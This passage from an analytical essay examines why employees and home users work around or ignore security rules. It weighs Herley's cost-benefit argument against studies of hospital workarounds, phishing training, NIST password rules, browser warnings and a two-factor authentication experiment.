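The 2014 analysis doesn't independently confirm the 2013 one, because both used interviews from the same company. The company recruited through an email newsletter, and the researchers interviewed the first people who replied, who each received the equivalent of about $40. Employees with a grievance about security may have been more likely to reply, and those with the most to hide less likely.

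The counts also depend heavily on how the researchers categorized what people said. The 2014 paper reports that 13 people used colleagues' accounts to get access they needed quickly, while the thesis, based on the same 118 interviews, reports 61. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these workarounds existed and of the reasons people gave for them, but not of how common they were, even in this one company.

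The survey reached far more people, but it recorded what they thought they would do. Blythe, Coventry and Little (2015), in *Unpacking security policy compliance*, cite research in which intentions accounted for only a third of the variation in people's behaviour. They also report that people who saw security as costly complied less in some studies, while another study found no relationship. They argue that the problem is partly that researchers often treat compliance as a single behaviour, when the reasons someone chooses a strong password may have no bearing on whether she installs updates. Questionnaires that ask about effort in general could add to the confusion, because they would mix costly rules with impossible ones.

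The more recent *Cybersecurity Challenge Analysis of Work-from-Anywhere (WFA) and Recommendations* (2024) seems to contradict the findings from the energy company. Remote workers in the study generally reported that they complied with their employers' policies, whatever their knowledge of IT. Their employers may have had workable rules, but people can easily say yes to a general question about compliance. The energy company's employees also said they cared about security before they described what they did with passwords and drives. Only a small percentage of the remote workers always contacted IT when they needed technical help. Most did so occasionally or never, and it would be useful to know what they did instead.

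None of these studies counted the breaches that resulted from workarounds, so the employees who emailed restricted files may have caused serious leaks or none. Employees implied that they had done this many times and nothing bad had happened. That is weak evidence of safety, because a leak can go unnoticed and the person who caused it may never hear about it.

### Workarounds in hospitals

In a hospital, both delays and workarounds can injure people. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT workers and technology managers. They also shadowed clinicians, so they didn't have to rely entirely on what people told them.

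Researchers found locked supply rooms in emergency departments with the code written on the door, so that a clinician who forgot it could still get emergency supplies. Staff in one hospital taped a shared password to the medical device it unlocked. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes two small Swedish hospitals where staff wrote a password on the wall of a consultation room and left the patient registration system logged in for everybody.

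Automatic logouts caused particular trouble. One physician had to log in again whenever a dictation system had been idle for five minutes. Each login took a minute, and he estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. Clinicians elsewhere put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected when they had walked away. At another hospital, the most junior member of the team was expected to go around pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent logouts.

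These logouts cause a great deal of friction, but a nurse at another hospital faced something closer to a block. The system wouldn't let her log in while she was still logged in on another computer, and she sometimes discovered this after putting on a sterile gown for surgery. She could take off the gown and go to the other computer, or shout for a colleague to stop working and log her out.

There is some evidence of the harm logouts are meant to prevent. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians ordered medication for the wrong patient because someone had left a different patient's record open. They also mention a technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. They collected cases without counting how often each kind occurred, so nobody can tell from them whether the workarounds harmed more patients than the delays would have.

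The insurance employee in the earlier example saved herself trouble by putting her customers at risk. A clinician who keeps a session open may be acting for the patient, who can be harmed both by the delay of logging in again and by a mistake made in the open session. That makes it hard to treat the clinician as careless, and hospitals mostly don't. Koppel and colleagues found that workarounds usually went unnoticed and unpunished, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice.

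Managers may stop tolerating workarounds when something goes wrong. Nurses in *I know I shouldn't but …* said that managers tacitly expected them to break policy and ignored it when they did, but wouldn't support them after an incident. In one hospital, only permanent staff were supposed to hold the keys, yet managers would put a casual nurse in charge of a ward if necessary. One casual nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything happened. A penalty that depends on the outcome mainly determines who takes the blame. It does little to deter the workaround, because the ward still needs someone with the keys that night.

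Hospital staff still describe the same problems. For *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (2025), Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues interviewed 26 people at three German hospitals and one American one. Staff shared logins because there were too few computers and they didn't want to wait, and one person's computers took three to eight minutes to start in the morning. The researchers deliberately looked for people with experience of workarounds, so the interviews don't measure how common workarounds are. Many of the obstacles were also software or equipment failings unrelated to security.

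On night shifts, an ordinary computer problem could block work. One person said the only support available at night was an on-call service for emergencies. Staff described writing their notes on paper and typing them into the system once someone had fixed the problem, often after their shift had ended.

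## The economic argument for ignoring security advice

People at home also get security advice from banks, websites and browser makers, but no employer can discipline them for ignoring it. Most ignore it. Herley argued in 2009 that this is rational, because following much of the advice would cost them more than the attacks do.

His argument starts from the fact that advice costs effort for everyone who follows it, often every day, whether or not an attacker ever comes near them. The only people who gain are those who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose a fraction p of users fall victim to some attack each year, and each victim suffers a harm H, measured in hours or money. If following the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the average user gains Δp × H. The advice is worth its cost only if

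cost < Δp × H

The employee in the earlier example used much the same test once her goodwill had run out. Herley cites the compliance budget and thinks most users have already exhausted theirs. At the time, the US government's computer emergency team offered users 51 security tips, each at least a page long.

People who write security advice tend to ask only whether it reduces risk at all, not how much effort it takes to follow. Almost any advice passes that test. They also tend to describe the worst case, in which the reader becomes a victim and suffers the full harm, H. The average user loses only p × H, where p is the share of users who become victims each year. If p is 0.37%, a victim's loss is about 270 times the average.

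### Two ways for advice to cost too much

Advice does net harm if it costs more than Δp × H, the harm it prevents. If it costs more than p × H, the total harm from the attack, it would do net harm even if it worked perfectly.

Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. The average user loses six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes half a second a day and prevents a quarter of these attacks would take about twice as much time as it saves, but a more effective version could be worthwhile. A precaution that takes two seconds a day would take about twice as much time as the attacks themselves, so even if it prevented all of them, it would have to become quicker to be worthwhile.

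Small amounts of effort add up across a population. Herley valued users' time at twice the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and assumed that 180 million American adults were online. An hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each costs $15.9 billion a year. He suggested that anyone writing security advice should think of users as a single professional who bills at $2.6 billion an hour.

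Nobody would pay users $14.50 for an hour made up of scattered seconds, so Herley's estimates in the billions of dollars are best read as a way of comparing time with money. His main comparison for phishing is in minutes on both sides, so it doesn't depend on the wage. One can also object that a second lost by each of 180 million people matters less than the same total lost by a few victims.

### Password rules

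Websites told users to choose long passwords, mix different types of characters, avoid dictionary words, change passwords often, and never write them down, share them or reuse them. Earlier research by Herley and a colleague found that the typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords. Obeying the rule against reuse would mean remembering nearly four times as many passwords.

Most of these password rules do nothing against two of the main ways of stealing passwords. In phishing, a fake website or message tricks the user into handing the password over, and in keylogging, a malicious program records it as the user types. Both methods capture a strong password as easily as a weak one. A strong password is harder to guess, but a site that locks an account after a few wrong attempts can stop most guessing even if the password is a six-digit PIN.

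Herley used PayPal's fraud losses, which he took to be $8.8 million a year, to estimate the maximum benefit of following its security advice. PayPal had 70 million active users, so by his estimate all of its advice combined could save each user at most about 13 cents a year, or one minute's pay at the minimum wage. This estimate is shaky. An executive had said that fraud ran at 41 basis points (0.41%), but Herley used 0.49% and applied that rate to PayPal's revenue. Payment companies usually quote fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is far larger than their revenue, so the true maximum may have been well above 13 cents.

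Official guidance has since moved a long way towards his view. The table compares his objections with the current rules in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Rule for users | Herley's objection in 2009 | NIST's current position |
|---|---|---|
| Make it long | Adds little where the site limits guesses | At least 15 characters, or 8 with a second factor |
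| Mix types of characters | Same | Sites must not require it |
| Avoid common words | Same | Sites must reject common or compromised passwords |
| Write nothing down | Helps only against someone who can reach the note | Users may memorise or record passwords, and sites must allow password managers |
| Change it often | Helps only if the thief waits before using it | Sites must not require routine changes, only a change after signs of compromise |

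NIST also warns that very large lists of banned passwords add little, because sites already limit the number of guesses. Herley made the same argument about strong passwords. But NIST's 15-character minimum makes users type more than many sites did in 2009. Length matters most when a thief has copied a site's password file and can guess without limit, a case Herley treated as an exception. The rules in NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* cover only people logging in to government systems, so a private website can still require a new password every month.

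His objection to the rule against reusing passwords has aged worst. He thought that a password stolen from one site would endanger a user's other accounts mainly if the user had been phished or a dishonest employee had taken it. He left out outside attackers who steal a site's entire password file and try its contents elsewhere, which is now a routine attack. The rule also takes less effort to follow now, because a password manager can generate, store and fill in 25 passwords as easily as six. The rule may well pass his test today, even if it failed in 2009.

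### Reading web addresses

Early advice on phishing was to watch for emails full of spelling mistakes and web addresses made only of numbers. Phishers responded with addresses that looked right, such as PayPal's with the digit 1 in place of the final letter, so the advice grew to include checking for misspelled addresses. Later, phishers put PayPal's complete address at the front of a longer one that ended in their own. A user who had learned to look for PayPal's address would find it there and feel reassured, even though the end of a site's name shows who controls it.

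Herley lists exceptions that someone carefully reading web addresses would also have to know. Bank of Ireland's customers banked at a site called 365online, which doesn't contain the bank's name. Amazon controlled the British version of its address, but Bank of the West didn't. Even someone who learned all this could recognise only some bad addresses and could never be sure that an address was good.

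He then compared the time this takes with the time it could save. He used an estimate from earlier research that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. The average user therefore lost 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

The ten hours and the daily minute are both assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if either is far off. A minute a day would be worthwhile only if each victim lost at least 1,644 hours, about 41 weeks of full-time work, and the checking prevented every case. A user who checked for only ten seconds once a week would spend almost nine minutes a year, about four times the average loss per user. The paper mistakenly gives 0.36 seconds a day as the most time that advice could take if it halved the risk of phishing. That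 is the limit for advice that removes the risk completely, and halving the risk would justify only 0.18 seconds.

Schneier (2009) endorsed the argument on his security blog in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, and a reader objected that phishing would become more lucrative, and so more common, if people stopped learning to read addresses. The objection to the method is fair, because the harm we observe is what remains after some people have taken precautions, and those precautions may prevent more harm than we observe. For phishing, though, the gap between the time lost to attacks and the time spent on precautions is too wide for this to matter much. If each victim loses ten hours, phishing would have to catch 61% of users every year before a minute a day of precautions saved as much time as it took.

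Victims also lose money, which Herley estimated at $60 million a year across the United States, or 33 cents per user. Users were spared much of this loss because large American banks promised to refund unauthorised transfers. Federal rules also capped customers' liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days, even if they had written their PIN on their card. Nervous customers could cost the banks more than phishers did. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bill would be $48 million.

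### The same calculation with 2025 losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $215.8 million in losses from phishing and spoofing, and $20.877 billion from all internet crime reported to the bureau. The table repeats the calculation with these losses, keeping the 2009 wage and population so that only the losses change. The last column shows how long each user could spend per day on precautions that prevented all the losses.

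| Losses counted | Total | Per user per year | Break-even time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, Herley's 2009 estimate | $60 million | $0.33 | 0.2 seconds |
| Phishing and spoofing, 2025 | $215.8 million | $1.20 | 0.8 seconds |
| The same plus business email compromise, 2025 | $3.26 billion | $18 | 12 seconds |
| All reported internet crime, 2025 | $20.88 billion | $116 | 79 seconds |

On the narrow count, spending a minute a day reading addresses still costs about 74 times the amount lost to phishing. Assuming a higher wage or a larger online population would widen the gap, because either would raise the cost of checking but not the reported losses.

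But the narrow count is probably too low. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a theft that began with a phishing message may be listed under another, such as business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate an email account to get a company to send them money. Even if address checking also prevented all losses from business email compromise, a very generous assumption, a minute of checking a day would cost almost five times what it saved.

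Many victims also never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times what the FBI recorded (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). If phishing losses are also seven times higher, the break-even time rises to about six seconds a day.

Only the last row of the table would justify spending a minute a day, and only if that minute prevented more than three-quarters of all reported internet crime. Reading web addresses can't prevent that much, because the largest category is investment fraud, in which victims are often persuaded over weeks to send money to a fake trading platform whose address may be exactly the one they expected.

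### Certificate warnings

A website uses a certificate to prove to the browser that it controls its address. This is meant to stop someone on the network from secretly getting between the user and the site. If the certificate has expired or doesn't match the address, the browser shows a warning. In 2009, Firefox users who wanted to continue had to get through two pages of warnings, fetch the certificate, view it and then add an exception.

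Herley could find no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the errors came from legitimate sites with badly managed certificates. Phishing sites rarely caused one, because most had no certificate and the few that did had valid ones. He concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of the warnings were false alarms. With p close to zero, no warning that takes any time can pass his test.

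His evidence is weaker than it sounds. A user who turns back at a warning never learns whether someone was intercepting the connection, so the attacks that warnings prevent go unrecorded. Interception may also be rare because certificates make it difficult. He accepted that browsers needed certificates, but objected to asking users to act on certificate errors.

Browser makers have since added warnings, but they now pay more attention to how often people see them. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reported in October 2026 that this had become the default for everyone. Chrome doesn't keep repeating the warning for sites the user has approved,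 according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

Before making the change, Google (2025) ran an experiment to check that users wouldn't see too many warnings. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Herley wanted this kind of measurement, at least of the burden on users. If each warning takes five seconds, one a week adds up to 4.3 minutes a year. To save as much time as they take, the warnings would have to prevent a ten-hour loss for about 1 user in 140 every year, which seems like a lot for an attack that few people ever encounter.

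The warnings may do more good through their effect on website owners. Google contacted companies responsible for many of the unencrypted visits and expected them to switch to encrypted connections before the new default arrived. A company that switches does the work once, and all its visitors are better protected without having to decide anything.

The next change relies on the same pressure. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an older type of cryptographic key. If the threat of this warning prompts sites to replace their certificates in time, few people will see it. Most of those who do will probably be visiting an honest site that missed the deadline, so for them it will be another false alarm.

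None of this does much against phishing, since a phisher can get a valid certificate for an address he controls.

### How much phishing training reduces the risk

Applying the inequality to training requires knowing Δp, which Herley could mostly only bound from above. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that comes close to measuring it. UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds during 2023. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link in an email saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while those in the control group who clicked saw an error page.

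Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Staff also had to take a separate annual course, and those who had finished it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

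After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made an employee 9.5% less likely to click. If training cut the yearly risk of becoming a phishing victim (p = 0.0037) by the same proportion, and each victim lost ten hours, it would save the average person about 13 seconds a year.

The employees spent roughly that much time on it. The trained groups clicked 15,332 times over the eight months, or about once per person. More than half of the resulting sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The employees almost certainly weren't doing this arithmetic when they closed the page, but they lost little by closing it.

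Employees in the trial completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so there is no sign that they stopped engaging because repeated sessions wore them out, an explanation the compliance budget might suggest. But a short session every few months is a small demand, so this result is only weak evidence about people who face security tasks all day.

Interactive training may work better. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who had received one but not finished it. People who choose to finish may be more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a page of static advice brought no such improvement. Employees who completed several static sessions did worse with each one, possibly because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several.

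The trial is a limited measure of Δp because it took place in a single organisation and counted clicks, and a person can click on a link but still refuse to enter a password. But the result fits an earlier randomised trial in which 14,000 employees of another organisation got no benefit from similar training.

A hospital also has far more at stake than ten hours of one employee's time, since a single stolen password can expose patients' records. That makes H much larger, but it barely strengthens the case for training, because an attacker may need only one person to click. Suppose an attacker emails 100 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.997%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 99.98%.

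Ho and colleagues therefore expect a better return from technical protections. A password manager that fills in a password only at the correct address does the checking people were supposed to do by eye, and using it takes them almost no time.

### What Herley recommended

Herley thought that much security advice, perhaps most, has some benefit, and that users are better off with strong passwords than weak ones. In a note at the end of the paper, he asks readers not to take it as encouragement to ignore security policies. He objected that following the advice takes too much effort for the benefit it offers. He found this encouraging, because people who turn down a bad bargain may accept a better one. Whether users know enough about the risks to make a rational choice is a separate question.

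Herley wanted researchers to start by measuring how many people each attack harms. He had no such estimate for most attacks on passwords, and without one, people who write security advice assume the worst case. The FBI's figures only partly fill this gap, because they count complaints and so miss victims who don't report the crime. They also don't show which precaution would have helped.

He also wanted the burden of advice to fall on the people most at risk. One system he praised taught people about phishing only after they had responded to a fake phishing message. The hospital's training worked on the same principle, but avoiding one fake phishing email was a poor sign that someone didn't need help. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the last.

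The people who stand to lose the most may be easier to identify. In the FBI's figures for 2025, people aged 60 and over lost an average of about $38,000 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Advice aimed at older people could therefore take more of their time and still be worthwhile.

Retiring old security advice is hard. Herley compared it to declassifying documents, where the person who decides bears all of the downside and gets none of the benefit. A security manager who drops the monthly password change will be blamed if someone later misuses an old password, and nobody will thank her for the minutes she saved. A national standard that forbids routine changes gives her some protection from blame, which may be one of the more useful effects of NIST's rules.

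Finally, he wanted advice in order of importance. Users can't follow 51 tips, so they will choose a few, and an unordered list doesn't help them choose. A list ordered by reported losses in 2025 would put investment fraud first, with 40 times the losses of phishing. Investment fraud losses came to $8.6 billion, or about $48 for each of the 180 million users in the original calculation. Most people could read a warning about fake investment platforms in a minute. If it prevented 5% of those losses, it would be worth about ten minutes of every user's time each year.

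## Whether users who reject security are making a rational choice

Calling it rational to ignore security advice can mean that ignoring it is best for the user, that it is best for everyone affected, or that the user decided by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Herley's calculation compares effort with harm, so it bears on whether users end up better off, regardless of whether they thought about the choice.

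The insurance employee's recipient check shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The check takes what feels like four minutes of effort, and she thinks it is worth one. If she weighs this up and skips the check, she has calculated and is better off, but her customers may not be. A colleague who skips it because he clicks past every dialog is also better off, without calculating anything. If the company dismisses people who send files to the wrong address and she has never heard of this rule, she can weigh everything she knows and still make a choice that is bad for her. And if the file holds only blank claim forms, the check protects nobody, so skipping it is best overall, but it can still be the wrong choice for her if her manager disciplines people for skipping it.

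### A bank account with known risks

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to judge whether a user chose well, because nobody knows the risk she faced. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) avoided this problem in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* by setting the risk themselves. The title contrasts Herley's view with an old joke that users will always pick dancing pigs over security.

Researchers built a website that worked like an online bank and recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted five days, and at the end participants kept whatever was in their account, up to $5. Some started with $5 and had to log in daily to keep it. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar for each day they logged in.

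The site told each participant the chance of a hack, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. The hacker was a script that emptied accounts at random, and participants knew this. The site then offered two-factor authentication (2FA), which meant typing in a code from a text message as well as a password at every login. It also told them the share of hacks 2FA would stop, which was either 50% or 90%.

To measure the cost, the researchers timed how long people spent on the 2FA screens and valued that time at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of the average Mechanical Turk wage. For people who declined 2FA, they assumed twice the average cost. Turning it on was the better choice if

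time × wage < protection × risk × $5

With a 1% risk and 50% protection, the right-hand side is 2.5 cents, which is worth 18 seconds of a person's time. With a 20% risk it is 50 cents, or six minutes, and with a 50% risk and 90% protection it is $2.25, or 27 minutes. By the researchers' figures, setting up 2FA and using it for five days took about three minutes. 2FA was therefore never worth the time at the lowest risk and always worth it at the highest. In between, it depended on how quick the person was.

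In the first round, 48% of the 125 people who finished chose the option that paid best. Of the 107 who went on to play the second round, 58% did. Choosing at random would have been right about 50% of the time. The table breaks the results down by risk. The last column follows from the others, since the right answer at the two extremes was the same for everybody.

| Risk level | Chose best, round 1 | Chose best, round 2 | Turned on 2FA, rounds 1 and 2 |
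|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% | 67%, then 54% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% | Right answer varied by person |
| Highest | 63% | 75% | 63%, then 75% |

Redmiles and colleagues conclude that people chose more rationally when the risk was higher. But in the first round, people who ignored the risk would have produced much the same pattern. About two-thirds turned on 2FA at both the lowest and the highest risk, which was a mistake at the lowest and correct at the highest. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' regression, in which a higher stated risk made people more likely to turn it on. The second round is better evidence that people responded to risk, since uptake was 21 percentage points higher at the highest risk than at the lowest.

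Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson's *Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that at medium risk, 2FA was worth the time for 64% of those who turned it on in the first round and 69% of those who did so in the second.

At the lowest risk level, the most common mistake was choosing too much security. Spending three minutes for a benefit of 2.5 cents makes sense only for someone who values their time at about 50 cents an hour or less. Participants may have chosen the option that looked safe because a university was running the study, or few of them may have done the calculation. Either way, they don't seem to reject security whenever it takes more time than it is worth.

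The scoring may have understated the benefit of 2FA, because the researchers ran their script every evening but counted the stated risk only once for the whole game. If each evening carried the full risk, the benefit at the lowest risk was up to about 22 cents, close to the cost of around 26 cents, so those who took 2FA at that risk level made a smaller mistake than it seems. At medium risk, 2FA would then have been worth the cost for nearly everybody, and more of those who declined it would have been wrong.

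### Past choices and known costs

Each participant faced a new, randomly assigned risk in the second game, so the best choice often changed, but participants mostly repeated their first choice. The odds of turning on 2FA in the second game were 83 times as high for those who had turned it on in the first as for those who had not, although with so few participants the true figure could be between about 21 and 326. By itself, the first choice accounted for about 35% of the variation in second-game choices.

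Adding how long each person first took to sign up and log in raised this to 52%. Slow users were less likely to turn on 2FA, as one would expect if they had learned how long logging in took them. Adding the conditions of the new game, including the stated risk, raised it only to 61%. People seem to have relied most on what they had done before, then on what they knew about how long the process took them, and least on the stated risk.

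They also had 2.3 times the odds of turning on 2FA when they started with the $5 than when they had to earn it, although the most they could take home was the same. Psychologists call this an endowment effect, in which people work harder to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value.

Participants with weak passwords were no more likely to choose 2FA. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that users may not see how their choices combine to affect their risk. That may be true in general, but passwords had no effect in the script, so participants in this game were right to ignore them when deciding whether to use 2FA.

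The participants were younger and better educated than Americans as a whole, and the stakes were small. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that no real website shows its users that they have a 20% chance of losing their money and that a text message will halve that risk. With exact odds on the screen, participants did about as well as if they had chosen at random on the first attempt, and somewhat better on the second. They would presumably find the choice harder without the odds.

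### The reasons people give

Asking people why they follow or ignore security advice is a more direct way to learn how they weigh the decision. Fagan and Khan (2016), in *Why Do They Do What They Do?*, surveyed 290 people on Mechanical Turk about updating software, using a password manager, using 2FA and changing passwords. Fagan (2017) gives more detail on the first three in *Emotionally and Socially Aware Approaches to Understanding and Changing Users’ Cybersecurity Behavior*.

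Of the 31 people who didn't use 2FA, 15 mentioned convenience as a reason, as did 7 of the 30 who didn't keep their software up to date. Effort matters, but most people in these groups gave other reasons. Among those who went without 2FA, 8 were confident in their current approach and 7 saw no risk in it.

The answers about password managers fit a simple cost explanation least well. Of the 38 people who didn't use one, 17 said they avoided it because they worried that it was unsafe, and half were confident in the way they already managed their passwords. Of the 41 who did use one, 37 mentioned convenience and only 22 mentioned security. Many people had apparently adopted a security measure because it saved them effort.

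These answers come from people explaining a choice they had already made. For every piece of advice, people who followed it saw more benefit in following it than non-followers did, and non-followers saw more benefit in not following it. Fagan attributes this to status quo bias, the tendency to favour what one already does. Someone who never considered 2FA can still give a sensible reason for not using it when surveyed, so citing cost doesn't prove that they weighed it when deciding.

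Other research also finds mixed motives. *How I learned to be secure (2016)*, a survey designed to represent the American population, found that people reject some advice because it is inconvenient or looks like marketing, and accept some because they trust the source rather than the content. Aurigemma, Mattson and Leonard asked why home users didn't use password managers. The reasons included not only perceived costs and benefits but also distrust of the technology and a lack of concern about the threat. Some people fully intended to use one but didn't, so people don't always adopt a security measure even when they judge it worthwhile.

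### How much cost explains at work

Researchers have run many workplace surveys in which employees rate how burdensome a security policy is and how far they comply with it. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy did a meta-analysis of 25 such studies. They expressed the link between each factor and compliance as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in compliance that the factor could account for by itself.

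| Factor | Correlation with compliance | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to complying | 0.571 | 33% |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.543 | 29% |
| What people who matter to the employee expect | 0.536 | 29% |
| Likelihood of detection | 0.411 | 17% |
| Severity of the threat | 0.336 | 11% |
| Perceived cost of complying | −0.331 | 11% |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 | 1% |
| Rewards | 0.048 | Under 1% |

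Perceived cost matters about as much as the perceived severity of the threat, and much less than attitude or norms. The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security*, a review of the same kind of research, also finds a reliable but weak link between cost and secure behaviour.

In *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*, Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) combined 92 studies, covering both home and work. When they estimated the effects of several factors together, they found no support for an effect of cost. People's beliefs that the measure would work and that they could carry it out mattered most.

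This evidence may understate the effect of cost, so it counts less against Herley and the compliance budget than it first appears to. "Attitude" in these surveys means how positively an employee values complying, and an employee who finds a rule laborious will probably value complying with it less. Cost could therefore affect compliance by changing attitude, and an analysis that held attitude constant would hide some of that effect. The factors that Mou and colleagues included raise a similar problem, because people who find a measure difficult are likely to doubt that they can carry it out.

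The surveys also compare people rather than rules. If everyone in a company has to change passwords monthly, their answers differ only in how much each of them minds. The correlation could be small even if compliance would jump when the company required changes only once a year. Only an experiment that changed the effort required could show that. Of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues combined, 21 asked what employees intended to do and only 5 asked whether they complied now (one asked both).

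The results do count against the idea that employees weigh only their personal gains and losses. The severity of punishment and the size of any reward should matter in that calculation, but they had the weakest links with compliance, while norms had some of the strongest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues find in a newer meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security*, that formal controls raise compliance partly by shaping how employees perceive informal controls. A rule may therefore work more by changing what employees think their colleagues expect than by changing what they stand to lose.

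### Objections and replies

**Users misjudge the risk.** For each piece of advice in Fagan's data, people who ignored it rated the risk of doing so lower than people who followed it, so some of them must be wrong. Employees at the energy company wrongly thought that deleting a file destroyed it. A choice based on a false belief about risk seems unlikely to be rational.

The best reply is that a mistaken belief makes a choice irrational only if correcting it would change the choice. On Herley's figures, reading web addresses took 164 times as long as the attacks it was meant to prevent, so a user who thought phishing ten times rarer than it is would still be right not to bother. Mistakes can also make people too cautious, as they did for the two-thirds of participants who bought protection against a 1% risk. The reply fails when the effort a measure takes is close to its benefit. Someone deciding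 whether to reuse a password needs to know how often thieves try stolen passwords on other sites, and if she badly underestimates this, she will choose wrongly.

The losses from rejecting security fall on other people. Fewer than 10% of the 215 comments Fagan analysed mentioned anyone else, and all of those came from people who followed the advice. If users don't consider others, a choice that is good for them can do others a lot of damage.

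The objection is right that rejection isn't always best for everyone. But counting the effects on other people doesn't always favour the measure, because they also bear some of its costs. Suppose the recipient check takes four minutes of an employee's time, for which the company pays $2, and a misdirected file does $50,000 of harm to customers. If one check in 10,000 catches such a file, each check prevents an average of $5 of harm and is worth doing, although the employee gains almost nothing. If only one in 100,000 does, each check prevents an average of 50 cents of harm and so costs $1.50 more than it saves. Employees may also care about the company more than the objection assumes, since their compliance was more strongly linked to the severity of the threat than to the severity of the punishment.

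Herley's test counts only the average loss, so it treats a small chance of losing one's savings as equivalent to a certain loss of a few dollars. Most people prefer the small certain loss, which is why they buy insurance.

How much difference this makes depends on how bad the disaster is. Suppose someone with $50,000 faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing 90% of it. Her average loss is $4.50. Economists often assume that losing half of one's money hurts equally at any level of wealth (logarithmic utility). The most she should then pay to remove the risk, x, satisfies

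ln(1 − x/50,000) = 0.0001 × ln(0.1)

which gives about $11.50. Her fear of ruin is worth about two and a half times the average loss. At the $14.50 an hour that Herley used, it justifies about eight seconds a day of precautions instead of three. That could rescue a measure that narrowly failed his test, but not a minute a day spent reading addresses.

The objection is stronger for organisations. A hospital may go for years without a serious breach and then lose every patient's record at once, so an average loss calculated from those years will be far too low. Nobody can confidently say that a measure against such a breach costs more than it saves. The measure still has to work, though, and the phishing training at UC San Diego Health barely did.

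Users reject security largely out of habit rather than calculation, and many may never have made a decision about it at all. In the bank game, people mostly repeated their first decision even when the risk had changed. In Fagan's survey, many people without a password manager trusted what they already did.

It is reasonable for users to keep security habits that have worked when evaluating every precaution would take too much effort. Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that experts were unable or unwilling to say which precautions matter most, which leaves users with hundreds to consider. Working out the value of each would take longer than following some of them.

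Users learn much more from "what has worked" about the effort a security measure takes than about the risk it addresses. A user notices the effort of two-factor authentication every time she logs in, but if her account has a 1% yearly chance of being hacked, she will most likely go decades without a hack. She will quickly learn from experience that a measure is tiresome, but she will hardly be able to tell from it that the risk has doubled. Habits formed this way should reflect the effort reasonably well but lag behind changes in the threats.

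### Where rejection is the better choice

Individual users have the strongest case for rejecting a security measure when it takes repeated effort and prevents a small, rare or refundable loss. Examples include checking web addresses and changing passwords on a schedule.

Whether rejecting 2FA is rational depends on the account. Redmiles and colleagues analyzed what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered 2FA to workers, assuming that workers withdrew their earnings weekly and that 2FA stopped half of all hacks. The table shows how high the yearly risk of a hack would have to be for 2FA to be worth using.

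| Money in the account | Logs in weekly | Three times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| $741 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| $522 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| $261 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 14% |
| $52 | 21% | 35% | 68% |

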